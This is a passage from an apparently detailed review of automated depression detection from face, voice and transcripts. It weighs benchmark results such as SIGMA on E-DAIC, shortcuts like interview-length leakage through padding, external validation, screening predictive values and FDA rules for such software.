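Sex seems to matter less for smiling. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared OpenFace with expert coding of 24,600 images and found it equally accurate for men and women on action units 6 and 12. A second program, which was right about 94.5% of the time, sorted the images by sex. The study did not test the brow. In *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias* (2021), every model performed poorly on the brow action units (1, 2 and 4) across all groups by sex and race, because the training video contained few examples. Of the bias-reduction methods tried in that study, those with the highest accuracy for most groups were less even across groups than one that blocked group-specific information.

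Age and illness change the face, which may affect how accurately software places landmarks on it. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* cites a study by Taati and colleagues in which software placed landmarks significantly more accurately on older people living independently than on those with dementia. In facial paralysis, the errors are concentrated around the mouth, where smiles are measured. *Role for 2D image generated 3D face models* found substantial landmark error there when the two sides of the face moved very differently.

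In *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, Xu and colleagues retrained a model on images of 45 patients, which raised its accuracy on six emotions from 24% to 67%. It was still less accurate for severe paralysis (62%) than for mild (72%). Comparing patients only with their own past does not fully replace retraining, because if the software misses half of someone's smiles, a true rise from one smile a minute to two will appear as a rise from 0.5 to 1.

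Developers lack the images of people with Parkinson's disease that they need to retrain their detectors. *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly* warns that accuracy will drop significantly without such images and that very few exist. The 2026 review *A systemic review of facial expression recognition (FER) in stroke* found only one public collection of faces impaired by neurological disease that came with both landmarks and clinical details. It covers 14 people with stroke, 11 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and 11 healthy people, but none with Parkinson's disease. A clinic therefore cannot tell how much of a Parkinson's patient's low smile count is due to the disease and how much to detector error.

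Existing tools performed badly on autistic children, with an average F1 of about 0.3, so Ji and colleagues built a dataset for them. They retrained six models on expert-coded frames from 98 children, 66 of them autistic, and the best reached 0.52. The two figures come from different sets of frames and action units, so the true gain is uncertain. The gain also varied by action unit. For action unit 12, OpenFace had scored 0.58 and the best retrained model scored 0.84. Action unit 15 appears in only 684 of about 130,000 frames, too few for the models to learn it well, and no retrained model exceeded 0.28.

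### Deaf and hard-of-hearing patients

In signed languages, the face carries grammar as well as emotion. *Eyebrow position in grammatical and emotional expressions in Kazakh-Russian Sign Language* measured nine signers with OpenPose and found that their eyebrows rose both for surprise and for yes-or-no questions. A program that infers emotions from brow movements could therefore mistake a question for surprise, even if it measures the movement correctly.

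Funakoshi and Zhu (2025), in *Emotion Recognition in Signers*, tested how wrong. Two deaf actors signed 78 sentences in Japanese Sign Language, each with six emotions and a neutral expression. A model trained on people who do not sign classified 7.4% of the clips correctly, about half of what guessing would achieve. Three remedies raised the figure:

| Remedy | Clips classified correctly |
|---|---|
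| None | 7.4% |
| Retraining on British signers, with emotions inferred from the subtitles | 15.1% |
| The same, using only the two seconds after signing stops | 23.2% |
| Retraining with hand movement added, using the whole clip | 24.6% |

The gain from the last two seconds supports the idea that grammar was masking emotion, since the face no longer has to express grammar by then. But the best model still did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.21 over the full set. When one signer classified a sample of the other's clips, the score was 0.78, and a person who did not sign scored 0.58.

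Psychiatric Times (2026), in *The Importance of Improving Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Competency in Psychiatric Practice*, reports advice from a psychiatrist and two colleagues on adapting the mental status examination. For a patient who signs, the clinician can note the size and force of the signs instead of the volume and tone of the voice. Hard-of-hearing patients who speak are easier to overlook than patients who sign, because the software will process their recordings without giving an error. Reduced hearing can flatten the voice, which pitch software would record as monotony. Some patients also nod to hide that they have not understood, which would increase their measured head movement. A clinician who knows about the hearing loss can ask the patient to repeat the question back.

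## How well the indicators track depression, and what they add to the patient's words

An indicator can be consistent from one recording to the next and still be unrelated to depression. To test for a link, researchers train a model on recordings of many people and compare its output with a reference standard, usually a PHQ-8 score or a diagnosis. The clinician has already heard the patient's words, so the indicators also need *added value*, meaning that a model with the face and voice should be more accurate than one with only the transcript.

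### Scoring a model

For models that estimate severity, researchers often use the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC):

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the estimates and the true scores, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A perfect match gives 1. Unlike a correlation, the CCC falls when estimates are consistently too high or too low. If every estimate were three points above the true score and both standard deviations were 6, the correlation would still be 1, but the CCC would be 0.89. A model that gives everyone the same score has a CCC of 0, though its average error may look tolerable (about 5.4 points out of 24 on E-DAIC).

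The usual measure for models that separate depressed people from others is the AUC, the share of pairs of a depressed and a non-depressed person that the model ranks in the right order. E-DAIC's test set has 21 people with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more and 35 below it, so a model with an AUC of 0.89 orders about 654 of the 735 possible pairs correctly. Because the AUC does not depend on a cut-off but a clinic has to choose one, many papers also report the *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed group and for everyone else. Labelling all 56 people "not depressed" would give a macro-F1 of 0.38.

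### What the meta-analyses report

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 studies of the voice. Many had tried several models, so the researchers pooled the best and worst results separately. In the best results, models classified 81% of people correctly, detected 84% of depressed people (*sensitivity*) and recognised 83% of the others as not depressed (*specificity*). In the worst, the figures were 66%, 63% and 60%. Results in a new clinic would probably fall in between, because researchers can identify the best model only after testing them all. About 46% of participants were depressed in the studies that gave the figure, so a program that classified everyone as not depressed would be right about 54% of the time. Nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

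*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 80% across 43 studies and an AUC of 0.79 across 14. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was lower, at 0.71 across 16 studies, which suggests that some models gained accuracy by favouring whichever group was larger, depressed or non-depressed.

Voice and words seem to track depression equally well, but the two reviews selected results differently. Maran and colleagues' 81% comes from each study's best model, while Fisher and colleagues took one representative result per dataset. Guan and Yin's review of facial indicators is narrative and does not pool accuracy.

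Maran and colleagues found that the choice of reference standard made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the choice does not matter, because 51 studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, while only 10 used the Hamilton scale and 10 a version of the DSM. Clinicians' judgements are even rarer in research on language. Of the 99 language studies that Mao and colleagues reviewed, 77 used self-report scales, two used a clinician's diagnosis, and the rest did not report their criteria.

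A diagnosis is also an imperfect reference standard. In the DSM-5 field trials, the test–retest kappa for major depression was only about 0.20 to 0.39, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models*. When a model is tested against one such diagnosis, both the clinician's errors and the model's own lower its score.

### SIGMA, channel by channel

Pooled figures cannot show what the face and voice add, because the studies differ in many other ways. Tang and colleagues made the comparison within one system, SIGMA, in November 2026. For each utterance by an E-DAIC participant, their software produced one list of numbers for the words, one for the voice (average eGeMAPS values) and one for the face (average OpenFace values). A neural network processed the sequence of lists for each channel and let the channels influence one another. The model then estimated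 a single underlying severity, derived the answers to the eight PHQ-8 questions from it and added them up.

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results on the 56 test participants.

| Channels | CCC | Average error (PHQ-8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Words, voice and face | 0.762 | 3.30 |
| Words and voice | 0.766 | 3.31 |
| Words and face | 0.763 | 3.31 |
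| Words only | 0.746 | 3.36 |
| Voice only | 0.002 | 5.38 |
| Face only | 0.016 | 5.39 |

The highest CCC that Tang and colleagues found in earlier work on E-DAIC was 0.68, so SIGMA is strong by the standards of the field. But nearly all of its accuracy comes from the transcript. Adding the face and voice raised the CCC by 0.016, while results from repeated training of the words-only version had a standard deviation of 0.039.

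Tang and colleagues also tested the finished models by shuffling one channel at a time, so that each test participant had another participant's data for that channel. They counted how many predicted totals changed. Shuffling the voice data changed none of them, shuffling the face data changed 5%, and shuffling the transcripts changed 81% to 82%.

The training method partly explains this result. The researchers froze the weights of the finished text model and started each combined model from it, so training could add to the text model but not replace it. A model trained on all the channels together might have used the voice more. However, the voice-only and face-only models, which did not include the text model, did no better than guessing the average score.

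Even with all channels, SIGMA's estimates were skewed towards the middle of the scale. It scored people in the 0–4 range about 2.4 points too high, and people in the 10–19 range too low by about the same amount. At the usual cut-off of 10, it had a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.59. The average of the five versions' predictions missed 10 of the 21 people who had screened positive on the questionnaire, including three who had scored between 16 and 19.

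### Interview length hidden in the padding

Other researchers had reported that voice or face alone predicted depression with some accuracy on E-DAIC, and Tang and colleagues traced part of that accuracy to a technical error. Interviews in their data contain between 38 and 190 participant utterances, but the network needs tables of equal size, so the software adds rows of zeros to the shorter ones until they have 203 rows.

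The network reads each table forwards and backwards. On the backward pass, it goes through the empty rows before it reaches the participant's last utterance. An interview of 80 utterances has 123 empty rows, and one of 150 has 53. These rows change the network's internal state, so by the time it reaches the real data, that state contains information about the interview's length. Programmers can prevent this by marking where each sequence ends, which is called *packing*.

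Interview length correlates with severity in this corpus. A formula that used only the number of utterances reached a CCC of 0.14. Voice-only and face-only models reached about 0.2 when they processed the padding, but fell to the near-zero values in the table when packing excluded it. MLlm-DR's agreement of 0.22 from voice and face is similar, so it can't be attributed to behaviour until interview length is ruled out.

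Padding cannot explain everything, though. Among earlier results, Tang and colleagues list a 2025 system that used sound and video without a transcript, for which Li and others reported a CCC of 0.584. That system may have used richer features or exploited another shortcut.

### The interviewer's questions

Models that use the transcript can also take a shortcut by relying on the interviewer's prompts rather than the patient's words. In 2024 Sergio Burdisso and colleagues showed that the prompts of Ellie, the virtual interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, reveal a good deal about who is depressed. In March 2026 Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues extended the analysis to E-DAIC and the Italian ANDROIDS interviews.

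They mapped which parts of each interview the models relied on. A model trained on participants' words used the whole conversation, while one trained on the interviewer's words relied on a few short stretches. In the two DAIC collections, these were mainly the therapy questions described earlier and a question about how participants cope. The model gave little weight to other clinically relevant prompts, such as those about symptoms. In ANDROIDS, where interviewers spoke as little as possible, the stretches were questions about family, work and the past week.

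The shortcut can still work on people who were not in the training data. On the E-DAIC test set, one type of model had a macro-F1 of 0.56 using the interviewer's words and 0.40 using the participant's. On DAIC-WOZ, the same type did better with the participant's words.

Removing the interviewer made SIGMA more accurate, which is the opposite of what these results suggest. Leaving the interviewer in lowered the CCC by 0.027 to 0.089, depending on the channels, and raised the average error by 0.4 to 0.5 points. This may be because E-DAIC's transcripts are meant to contain only the participant. The interviewer turns that Tang and colleagues removed had been left in by mistake and made up a median of 8% of turns per interview, so they probably acted more like noise than like a script. They were also more common in the test set (12.7%) than in the training set (7.4%), so anything a model learned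 from them could easily have failed on new people.

The advantage of words over face and voice in SIGMA therefore does not depend on Ellie's questions. But the transcript still includes the participant's "yes, I do" about therapy, which a clinician can hear without software.

### What the text models respond to

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much text models depend on direct statements about symptoms. They used a language model to mark passages with much or little talk of symptoms in each E-DAIC interview, then ran a text model and an audio model on both kinds of passage from the same person. The text model's probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher in the passages with more talk of symptoms, while the audio model's hardly changed (−0.004).

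A text model's score should change when someone talks about hopelessness, but this means the score mostly reflects what the clinician has already heard. The flat audio score is harder to interpret. It could be flat because the voice carries signs of depression whatever the topic, in which case the audio model would usefully complement the words. It could also be flat because the model learned almost nothing, which the other results on E-DAIC make more likely.

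The same audit raises doubts about comparisons on E-DAIC's official test set, including those above. Ishikawa and Duke built 96 models from different combinations of channels and methods. They ranked the models once by cross-validation on the other 219 participants and once by performance on the 56 test participants. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the model that came first on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. When they redrew the 56 participants at random many times, the test set's top model stayed first in only 32% of the draws. SIGMA was tested on the same 56 people, and its AUC was 0.89 on them but 0.76 on the development set.

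To avoid relying on a small test group, Ishikawa and Duke also tested each of the 275 participants with a model trained on all the others. Combining text with a language model's own estimate gave a macro-F1 of 0.723, and adding voice and face did not consistently improve that score.

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, also found 20 people in E-DAIC whom the official files label as not depressed despite a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. They then tested a common way of enlarging small training sets, blending the data of two participants. When one of the two could be a test participant, test data leaked into training and inflated macro-F1 by 27 to 33 percentage points.

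Face and voice did poorly on E-DAIC in their study too, once that leak was removed. Simple classifiers had AUCs of 0.40 to 0.53 from the face and 0.53 to 0.58 from the voice. On 86 new participants, text alone reached an AUC of 0.71, and adding the other channels lowered it to 0.68.

The voice helped more on DAIC-WOZ, where Hamza-Cherif and Settouti used 74 voice measurements, taken 100 times a second and summarised by their average and spread. Adding them to text and face raised the macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.53. Of 180 people, 25 were classified correctly only with the voice and 9 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). Even with the voice, the model's AUC was only 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

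### The case for the face and voice

Supporters of behavioural indicators can object that E-DAIC is poorly suited to detecting them. SIGMA averaged the facial and vocal values over each utterance, so a brief smile in a long answer raised the mean only slightly. Tang and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the limits of the method from the limits of these features using their results.

The PHQ-8 label also favours the words over the behavioural indicators, because both the questionnaire and much of the transcript are the participant's own account of their symptoms. Someone who tells Ellie that they hardly sleep will probably give the same answer on the form, which has no question about a flat voice. The participants answered advertisements, so E-DAIC may contain few people whose movements have slowed enough for a camera to detect.

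C-MIND, the Chinese hospital dataset, avoids several of these problems. Senior psychiatrists diagnosed the patients, and everyone recorded in the same quiet room, about 20 cm from a studio microphone. Chen and colleagues extracted features from each channel in two ways, with standard tools and with large pretrained Qwen models, and trained six kinds of classifier on each. These are the best macro-F1 scores for the short interview answers, in percent:

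| Channel | Standard features | Features from a Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 91 (eGeMAPS) | 78 |
| Face | 73 (OpenFace) | 85 |
| Transcript | 64 (DeBERTa, a language model) | 65 |

Here the transcript is the weakest channel. The objection about coarse features holds for the face, where the richer encoder beat OpenFace by 12 points, but not for the voice, where eGeMAPS did better than the large model. eGeMAPS is the same feature set that had yielded nothing in SIGMA.

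The transcripts probably did badly because of what the participants talked about. The prompts asked them to describe something that had made them angry, a meaningful event and their favourite food, and each answer lasted 45 seconds. Ellie, by contrast, asks about sleep, mood and therapy. When a patient describes her favourite food, her words reveal little about depression, though her voice may reveal more. The indicators may therefore add more when the conversation is not about symptoms than in the clinical interviews they are meant for.

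The scores almost certainly overstate how well the indicators would perform in a clinic. The highest in the study, 94% from the voice in a picture-description task, was the best of 126 combinations of task, features and classifier. The test set was a fifth of the 169 participants, about 34 people, so each person counts for roughly three percentage points.

The patients' recordings were also longer than the controls'. Each Qwen feature is the largest value reached at any moment in a recording, which tends to rise with length, so the features could partly reflect duration. The psychiatrists diagnosed the patients face to face, so a flat voice may have influenced the diagnosis as well as the classifier's output. Many hospital patients also take medication that healthy volunteers do not.

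General-purpose multimodal models did not detect the behavioural signs of depression. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 46% when given the sound, video and transcript, while GPT-4o scored 61% from transcripts alone.

### Testing at another site

*External validation* means testing a finished model, unchanged, on people from another site, language or dataset. *Deep learning-based detection of depression by fusing auditory, visual and textual clues* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more encouraging results. The model used video, voice and text from interviews in which a chatbot asked about depressive symptoms. It had an AUC of 0.999 on 152 patients and 118 healthy controls, and 0.978 on 55 patients and 45 controls from a different region. Every combination of channels did worse on the second group, but the drop for the full model was small.

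The task was easier than it would be in a clinic because the second group went through the same chatbot interview and consisted of diagnosed patients and healthy people, with no doubtful cases in between.

Models do much worse when the interview changes as well. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced two public systems, one using text from the Chinese CMDC interviews and the other using text and voice from ANDROIDS. Each had a macro-F1 of about 0.95 on its own dataset. On E-DAIC, the CMDC system scored 0.238, and so did the ANDROIDS system with text and voice combined. Labelling all 275 people depressed gives exactly that score, so both systems presumably did that.

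A change of language explains part of the failure, but the CMDC system also did poorly on other Chinese interviews. On MODMA, a set of recordings from Lanzhou, its AUC was 0.67. On PDCH, a set of clinical consultations, its AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, depending on the Hamilton score used as the cutoff for depression.

In one case, voice transferred best. The ANDROIDS voice model, trained on Italian speech, had an AUC of 0.77 on the Chinese interviews in CMDC. The text model had an AUC of only 0.29, which is unsurprising for an Italian language model given Chinese. Voice measurements may transfer between languages better than words, but the same voice model had an AUC of only 0.52 on E-DAIC. A change of clinic alone can cause a large drop in performance, as Menne and colleagues found between two German cities.

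### Depression or something else

Nearly all of these figures measure how well a model separates depressed people from people without a disorder. A psychiatrist more often has to decide between depression and another condition. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected data for that harder question in *Differential Mental Disorder Detection with Psychology-Inspired Multimodal Stimuli*. They recorded 700 healthy people, 67 with depression, 112 with anxiety and 49 with schizophrenia, all with clinically verified diagnoses. Participants looked at pictures, listened to sounds, watched films, read a sad text aloud and answered a computer's questions.

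The model sorted people into four groups (healthy, depression, anxiety and schizophrenia) with 92% accuracy, but labelling everyone healthy would have been about 75% accurate. The comparisons between patient groups are more informative. The published percentages imply that the test set included 14 people with depression, 22 with anxiety and 10 with schizophrenia.

| Comparison | Model correct | Naming the larger group every time |
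|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | 25 of 36 (69%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Depression or schizophrenia | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Anxiety or schizophrenia | 27 of 32 (84%) | 22 of 32 (69%) |

Depression and anxiety were the hardest to tell apart. The reported precision and recall imply that the model identified only 6 of the 14 depressed patients and classified the other 8 as anxious. Voice was the most useful single channel in the four-way task, and video alone did much worse.

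The results for schizophrenia look better, but sex may account for some of them. In the full dataset, 78% of the people with schizophrenia were men, compared with 39% of those with depression and 23% of those with anxiety. A classifier that receives the voice will almost certainly detect sex. A rule that assigned every man to schizophrenia and every woman to anxiety would be right for 77% of those two groups, compared with 84% for the model.

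Zhou and colleagues gave each person one diagnosis, though they acknowledge that many patients have more than one. In the DAIC interviews, depression and anxiety scores overlapped so much that Scherer and colleagues merged them. It may therefore be a mistake to make a model choose between depression and anxiety for many patients, and these behaviours may indicate only general distress.

Researchers have paid less attention to medication than to diagnosis. Maran and colleagues list it, along with fatigue and anxiety, among the possible reasons why results vary so much between studies. The strongest evidence that drugs are not the whole explanation is Kayış and colleagues' study of patients who had not recently taken any psychiatric medication. That study cannot show whether a patient whose face has stiffened on an antipsychotic is also depressed. To find out, researchers would have to compare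 depressed and non-depressed people taking the same drug.

Parkinson's disease presents the same problem in a more severe form. Mao and colleagues excluded studies of depression caused by Parkinson's from their review of 264 papers. To test whether software can detect depression in people who already move slowly and smile little, researchers would need to record Parkinson's patients with and without depression. Patients' words would probably be more useful than their faces in that comparison, because the disease changes their expressions more than how they describe their feelings.

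## What the indicators can support in clinical decisions

How good the indicators need to be depends on the decision. Software that screens for depression has to pick out the depressed people among many who are well. If the notes only record how often a patient smiled, the count just has to be correct. A drug trial can use a measure that is far too noisy to assess any one patient, because the trial compares averages across groups.

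### Screening

Screening means testing people who have not come for help with depression, to find those who need a full assessment. The value of an alarm depends on how common depression is among the people tested, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of all-clears that are right:

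positive predictive value = depressed people flagged ÷ everyone flagged

negative predictive value = non-depressed people cleared ÷ everyone cleared

At the usual cut-off, SIGMA had a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.90. If a general practice used it on 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, it would flag 59 of the depressed patients and miss 41. It would also wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so only about 40% of the 149 patients flagged would be depressed. In a specialist clinic where 500 of the 1,000 were depressed, it would flag 295 of them, miss 205 and wrongly flag 50 others, so 86% of the patients flagged would be depressed.

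The obvious alternative is the PHQ-9, a one-page questionnaire that takes a few minutes. In the *BMJ*, Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019) pooled data from 58 studies of it. A score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85 against semi-structured diagnostic interviews.

| Test and setting (1,000 patients) | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are right |
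|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 100 depressed | 59 | 41 | 90 | 40% | 95% |
| PHQ-9, 100 depressed | 88 | 12 | 135 | 39% | 98% |
| SIGMA, 500 depressed | 295 | 205 | 50 | 86% | 69% |
| PHQ-9, 500 depressed | 440 | 60 | 75 | 85% | 88% |

A positive result from SIGMA is about as likely to be correct as one from the PHQ-9, but SIGMA misses more than three times as many depressed people. The 95% accuracy of SIGMA's negative results in the general practice is less reassuring than it seems, because 90% of all patients there were not depressed.

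Even this comparison overstates SIGMA's accuracy. Its reference standard was a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, so "depressed" in its rows means only that the person would have reached that score on a questionnaire that sometimes misclassifies people. If SIGMA's errors depend only on the questionnaire result, and the PHQ-8 is as accurate as the PHQ-9, SIGMA's sensitivity for a diagnosis of depression falls to 0.88 × 0.59 + 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.53, and its specificity to 0.83. Only about one in four alarms in the general practice would then be correct.

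The sensitivity of 0.59 is also based on only 21 people with high scores, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 0.77. A lower cut-off would find more people with high scores but raise more false alarms. Tang and colleagues tried choosing a cut-off on their development set, but this did not improve the results. Nearly all of SIGMA's accuracy comes from the transcript, so these figures give almost no support for using cameras or voice analysis, and a practice would get much the same results without them.

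The case for software is stronger where patients are not given a questionnaire. Videra Health's *npj Digital Medicine Publishes Videra Research on Single-Question Video Mental Health Assessment* describes a system that asks patients how they have been feeling lately, then uses their words and voice to estimate their scores on questionnaires for depression, anxiety and trauma. The company reports that, in data from more than 2,400 people, the system identified about 90% of those at risk, and that the assessment takes roughly a third of the time. The announcement does not give the specificity, so readers can't work out how likely a flagged patient is to be at risk. In the general practice above, there would be 90 false alarms at a specificity of 0.90 and 360 at 0.60.

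### Describing a patient at one visit

If an indicator is used to describe behaviour in an interview rather than to diagnose depression, it only needs to be measured accurately. Clinics can already use response delays and pauses in this way if each speaker has a separate microphone, and smile counts if the report also gives the share of usable video frames. Measurements of lip-corner lowering, and of eye contact on video calls, are still too inaccurate.

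The indicators are best supported as prompts for closer observation. A long response delay, for example, is a good reason for the clinician to replay an answer or watch the patient walk to the door. The clinician still has to decide whether a delay of 1.7 seconds amounts to psychomotor retardation. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, response delay correlated only modestly with the Hamilton item on retardation, so a clinic that classed every patient above a cut-off as "slowed" would often contradict its own raters.

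### Following one patient through treatment

To track severity, an indicator has to change when the patient's depression does, and by more than the smallest detectable change. Few studies have recorded the same patients often enough to test this. In Yamamoto and colleagues' clinic, changes in speech rate accounted for about a tenth of the variation in changes in Hamilton scores. A clinician who already has a PHQ-9 from each visit would learn little more about severity from speech rate. Using both may be more helpful when they disagree, for instance when the questionnaire score improves for two months but the patient's answers stay just as slow, though this needs testing.

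Grant and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of how behaviour changes during treatment, with an average of 43 participants. The only facial change that recurred was more smiling or mouth movement with improvement, which appeared in four of the 18 studies that included depressed patients. In one trial of 25 outpatients on the antidepressant sertraline, those who improved showed no significant change in behaviour. The reviewers concluded that the evidence cannot yet establish a behavioural profile of improvement.

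An early sign of response to treatment would be more valuable than another measure of severity. Antidepressants can take weeks to work, and a clinician who knew in the second week that a drug was failing could change it sooner. Grant and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which early improvement was associated with better outcomes in 15 of 16 studies. The usefulness of behavioural indicators here depends on whether behaviour changes before patients notice feeling better.

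Most of the 20 studies only compared behaviour before and after treatment, so they could not show whether behaviour predicts the outcome. A few did test this. Among 86 people in psychotherapy, a rise in positive facial expression during a session predicted a later fall in Hamilton scores (*p* = 0.018). Among 40 people who received mild electrical stimulation of the brain, those who touched themselves or objects more at the start reported more negative mood afterwards (*p* = 0.04). Among 68 people in cognitive behavioural therapy, those who moved less in step with their therapist at the start improved more (*p* = 0.02). Each study measured a different behaviour, so the findings do not confirm one another. The *p* values also do not show how often a clinician would be right about an individual patient. A fair test would record patients at the start and in week two, predict who will have recovered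 by week eight, and check whether the prediction is more accurate than one based on asking patients in week two how they feel.

### Telling disorders apart

Current models offer little help to a psychiatrist who is unsure whether a patient has depression or anxiety. When Zhou and colleagues' system chose between the two, it labelled most of the depressed patients as anxious, even though their diagnoses were already settled. Useful evidence would have to come from patients who were recorded while their diagnosis was in doubt and whom clinicians then followed until it was clear.

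Some diagnoses depend on information that a recorded interview may not contain. Major depression and the depressive phase of bipolar disorder can look alike, and the difference is whether the patient has ever had a manic episode. A sixteen-minute video includes that history only if the interviewer asks about it. Physical illness raises the same problem. In November 2025 an advisory committee told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that clinicians should evaluate patients fully before prescribing a digital mental-health device, and should look for conditions such as substance use and metabolic disease that can cause psychiatric symptoms. The committee was discussing generative AI, but its advice applies at least as well to software that cannot tell whether a thyroid problem is causing a patient's low mood.

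### Measuring outcomes in drug trials

Behavioural indicators have made the most regulatory progress in drug trials. Raters using the Hamilton scale at different sites disagree, which can hide a drug's effect. Software might ease this long-standing problem for sponsors.

The FDA runs a programme for such tools called Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND). If the agency *qualifies* a tool, any company can use it in drug development for one defined purpose, the "context of use". In January 2024 the FDA (2024) announced that ISTAND had accepted its first AI project, a tool that uses behavioural and physiological signs to estimate scores on the Hamilton scales for depression and anxiety. The applicant, which the FDA did not name, was Deliberate AI. Its chief executive described the process in *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND* (Aafjes,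 2026). The FDA took 25 months to accept the company's letter of intent.

Acceptance of a letter is the first of three steps, followed by a qualification plan and a full package of evidence. ISTAND began as a pilot in 2020. Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai announced its permanent status in *FDA Advances Drug Development Innovation by Establishing ISTAND as Permanent Qualification Program*, a post that PharmTech dates to 31 July 2025. As of 1 January 2026, the FDA (2026) had 16 ISTAND projects in development, 14 at the first step and two at the second, and had not yet qualified any.

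Deliberate AI's tool takes audio and video of the interview. The company wants to start with a "hybrid endpoint", in which a human rater still scores the patient and the software adds a second rating. The gain from averaging two equally good ratings follows from a standard formula:

reliability of the average = 2 × reliability of one ÷ (1 + reliability of one)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.70, the average of two has a reliability of 0.82. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to reliability, so a trial that needed 200 would need about 170. That is the best case, because the calculation assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. Ratings from the same interview share some of their error, for example when the patient was having an unusually bad day.

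Averaging across patients in a drug trial cannot remove an error that the drug itself causes. A sedating antidepressant might lift patients' mood but slow their speech, and software that counts slow speech as a sign of depression would then understate the benefit. A stimulating drug could produce the opposite error. Either error would affect the whole treatment group, so adding patients would give a more precise estimate with the same bias. Human raters can make the same mistake, but they can ask patients whether they feel sleepy.

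Aafjes reports that in a pilot the tool was more reliable than raters at trial sites typically are. This is the company's own cross-validation result, and it has had no outside test. Two further studies address different questions. One randomises the order in which 120 adults with depression talk to a human interviewer and a conversational AI, to test whether the AI interviews no worse than the human. According to Veeva's copy of the trial registration, the other is a large observational study meant to confirm the tool's accuracy across demographic groups.

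### Whether a report changes care

An accurate tool can still fail to help anyone. The clinician may ignore it, already know what it reports, or act on it in ways that make no difference. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers would have to assign clinicians at random to work with or without the report, then compare diagnoses, treatment and recovery.

Deliberate AI's studies do not do this, and neither did those of Kintsugi, a company that tried to bring a voice test for depression to the US market. According to Veeva's copy of the registration for Kintsugi's study, participants tried the voice device and had a structured diagnostic interview by video, a design that measures agreement with a diagnosis. Guan and Yin, who last updated their literature search on 30 September 2026, call a preregistered study of added benefit "the strongest next step" for facial analysis. They want researchers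 to set the cut-off, the rule for rejecting bad recordings and the referral pathway before looking at outcomes. A clinic should ask any vendor for a trial of this kind and, if there is none, treat claims of better diagnosis or recovery as untested.

Such evidence is scarce across medical AI. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission.

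The number of participants needed is one likely reason why studies have tested the indicators' accuracy more often than their effect on clinicians' decisions. If clinicians in general practice recognise half of their depressed patients and a report would raise this to 60%, a trial would need about 385 depressed patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If one patient in ten is depressed, that means recording about 3,850 people per group, and more once the researchers allow for similarities between patients of the same clinician. An accuracy study needs only a fraction of that number.

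### Harms

The most serious risk is missing a patient who has depression, and some of the patients SIGMA missed had scores in the moderately severe range. Indicators of face and voice are especially likely to miss severely ill patients who seem well, as Crown's suicidal patient did at first. A clinician in a hurry may take "all indicators within the usual range" to mean that the patient is well. A report should therefore never list an absence of signs as evidence against depression.

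False alarms do harm more slowly. Among the 90 people wrongly flagged in the general practice, some will worry, and some will have a phrase added to their record that stays there longer than the recording is kept. Guan and Yin list stigma and the use of such scores by employers and insurers among the risks, and ask for a way to challenge the result. Patients can dispute "you said you sleep badly" much more easily than "your pitch varies less than average". The errors of one model in the Pittsburgh dissertation suggest that the burden of false alarms could also fall more heavily on non-white patients.

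Patients may also say less once they know that software is scoring their faces. People in the SimSensei experiment were more open when they believed that no human controlled the interviewer, but that is little reassurance about patients who know that a doctor will receive a count of their smiles. If a patient starts to perform for the camera, both the indicator and the conversation become less useful.

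### Rules in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To be exempt, software must not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a signal acquisition system. It must also work with the kind of medical information clinicians discuss, support their judgement without replacing it, and let them review the basis for its recommendations.

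Software that measures a patient's face and voice will almost certainly fail the first condition. In the guidance, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA counts an image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. This would cover a recorded Zoom call. The FDA also gives the example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting set sentences, and classes it as a device. Neither passage mentions depression, and the guidance does not bind the courts, but a voice test for depression differs from the bronchitis example only in the illness.

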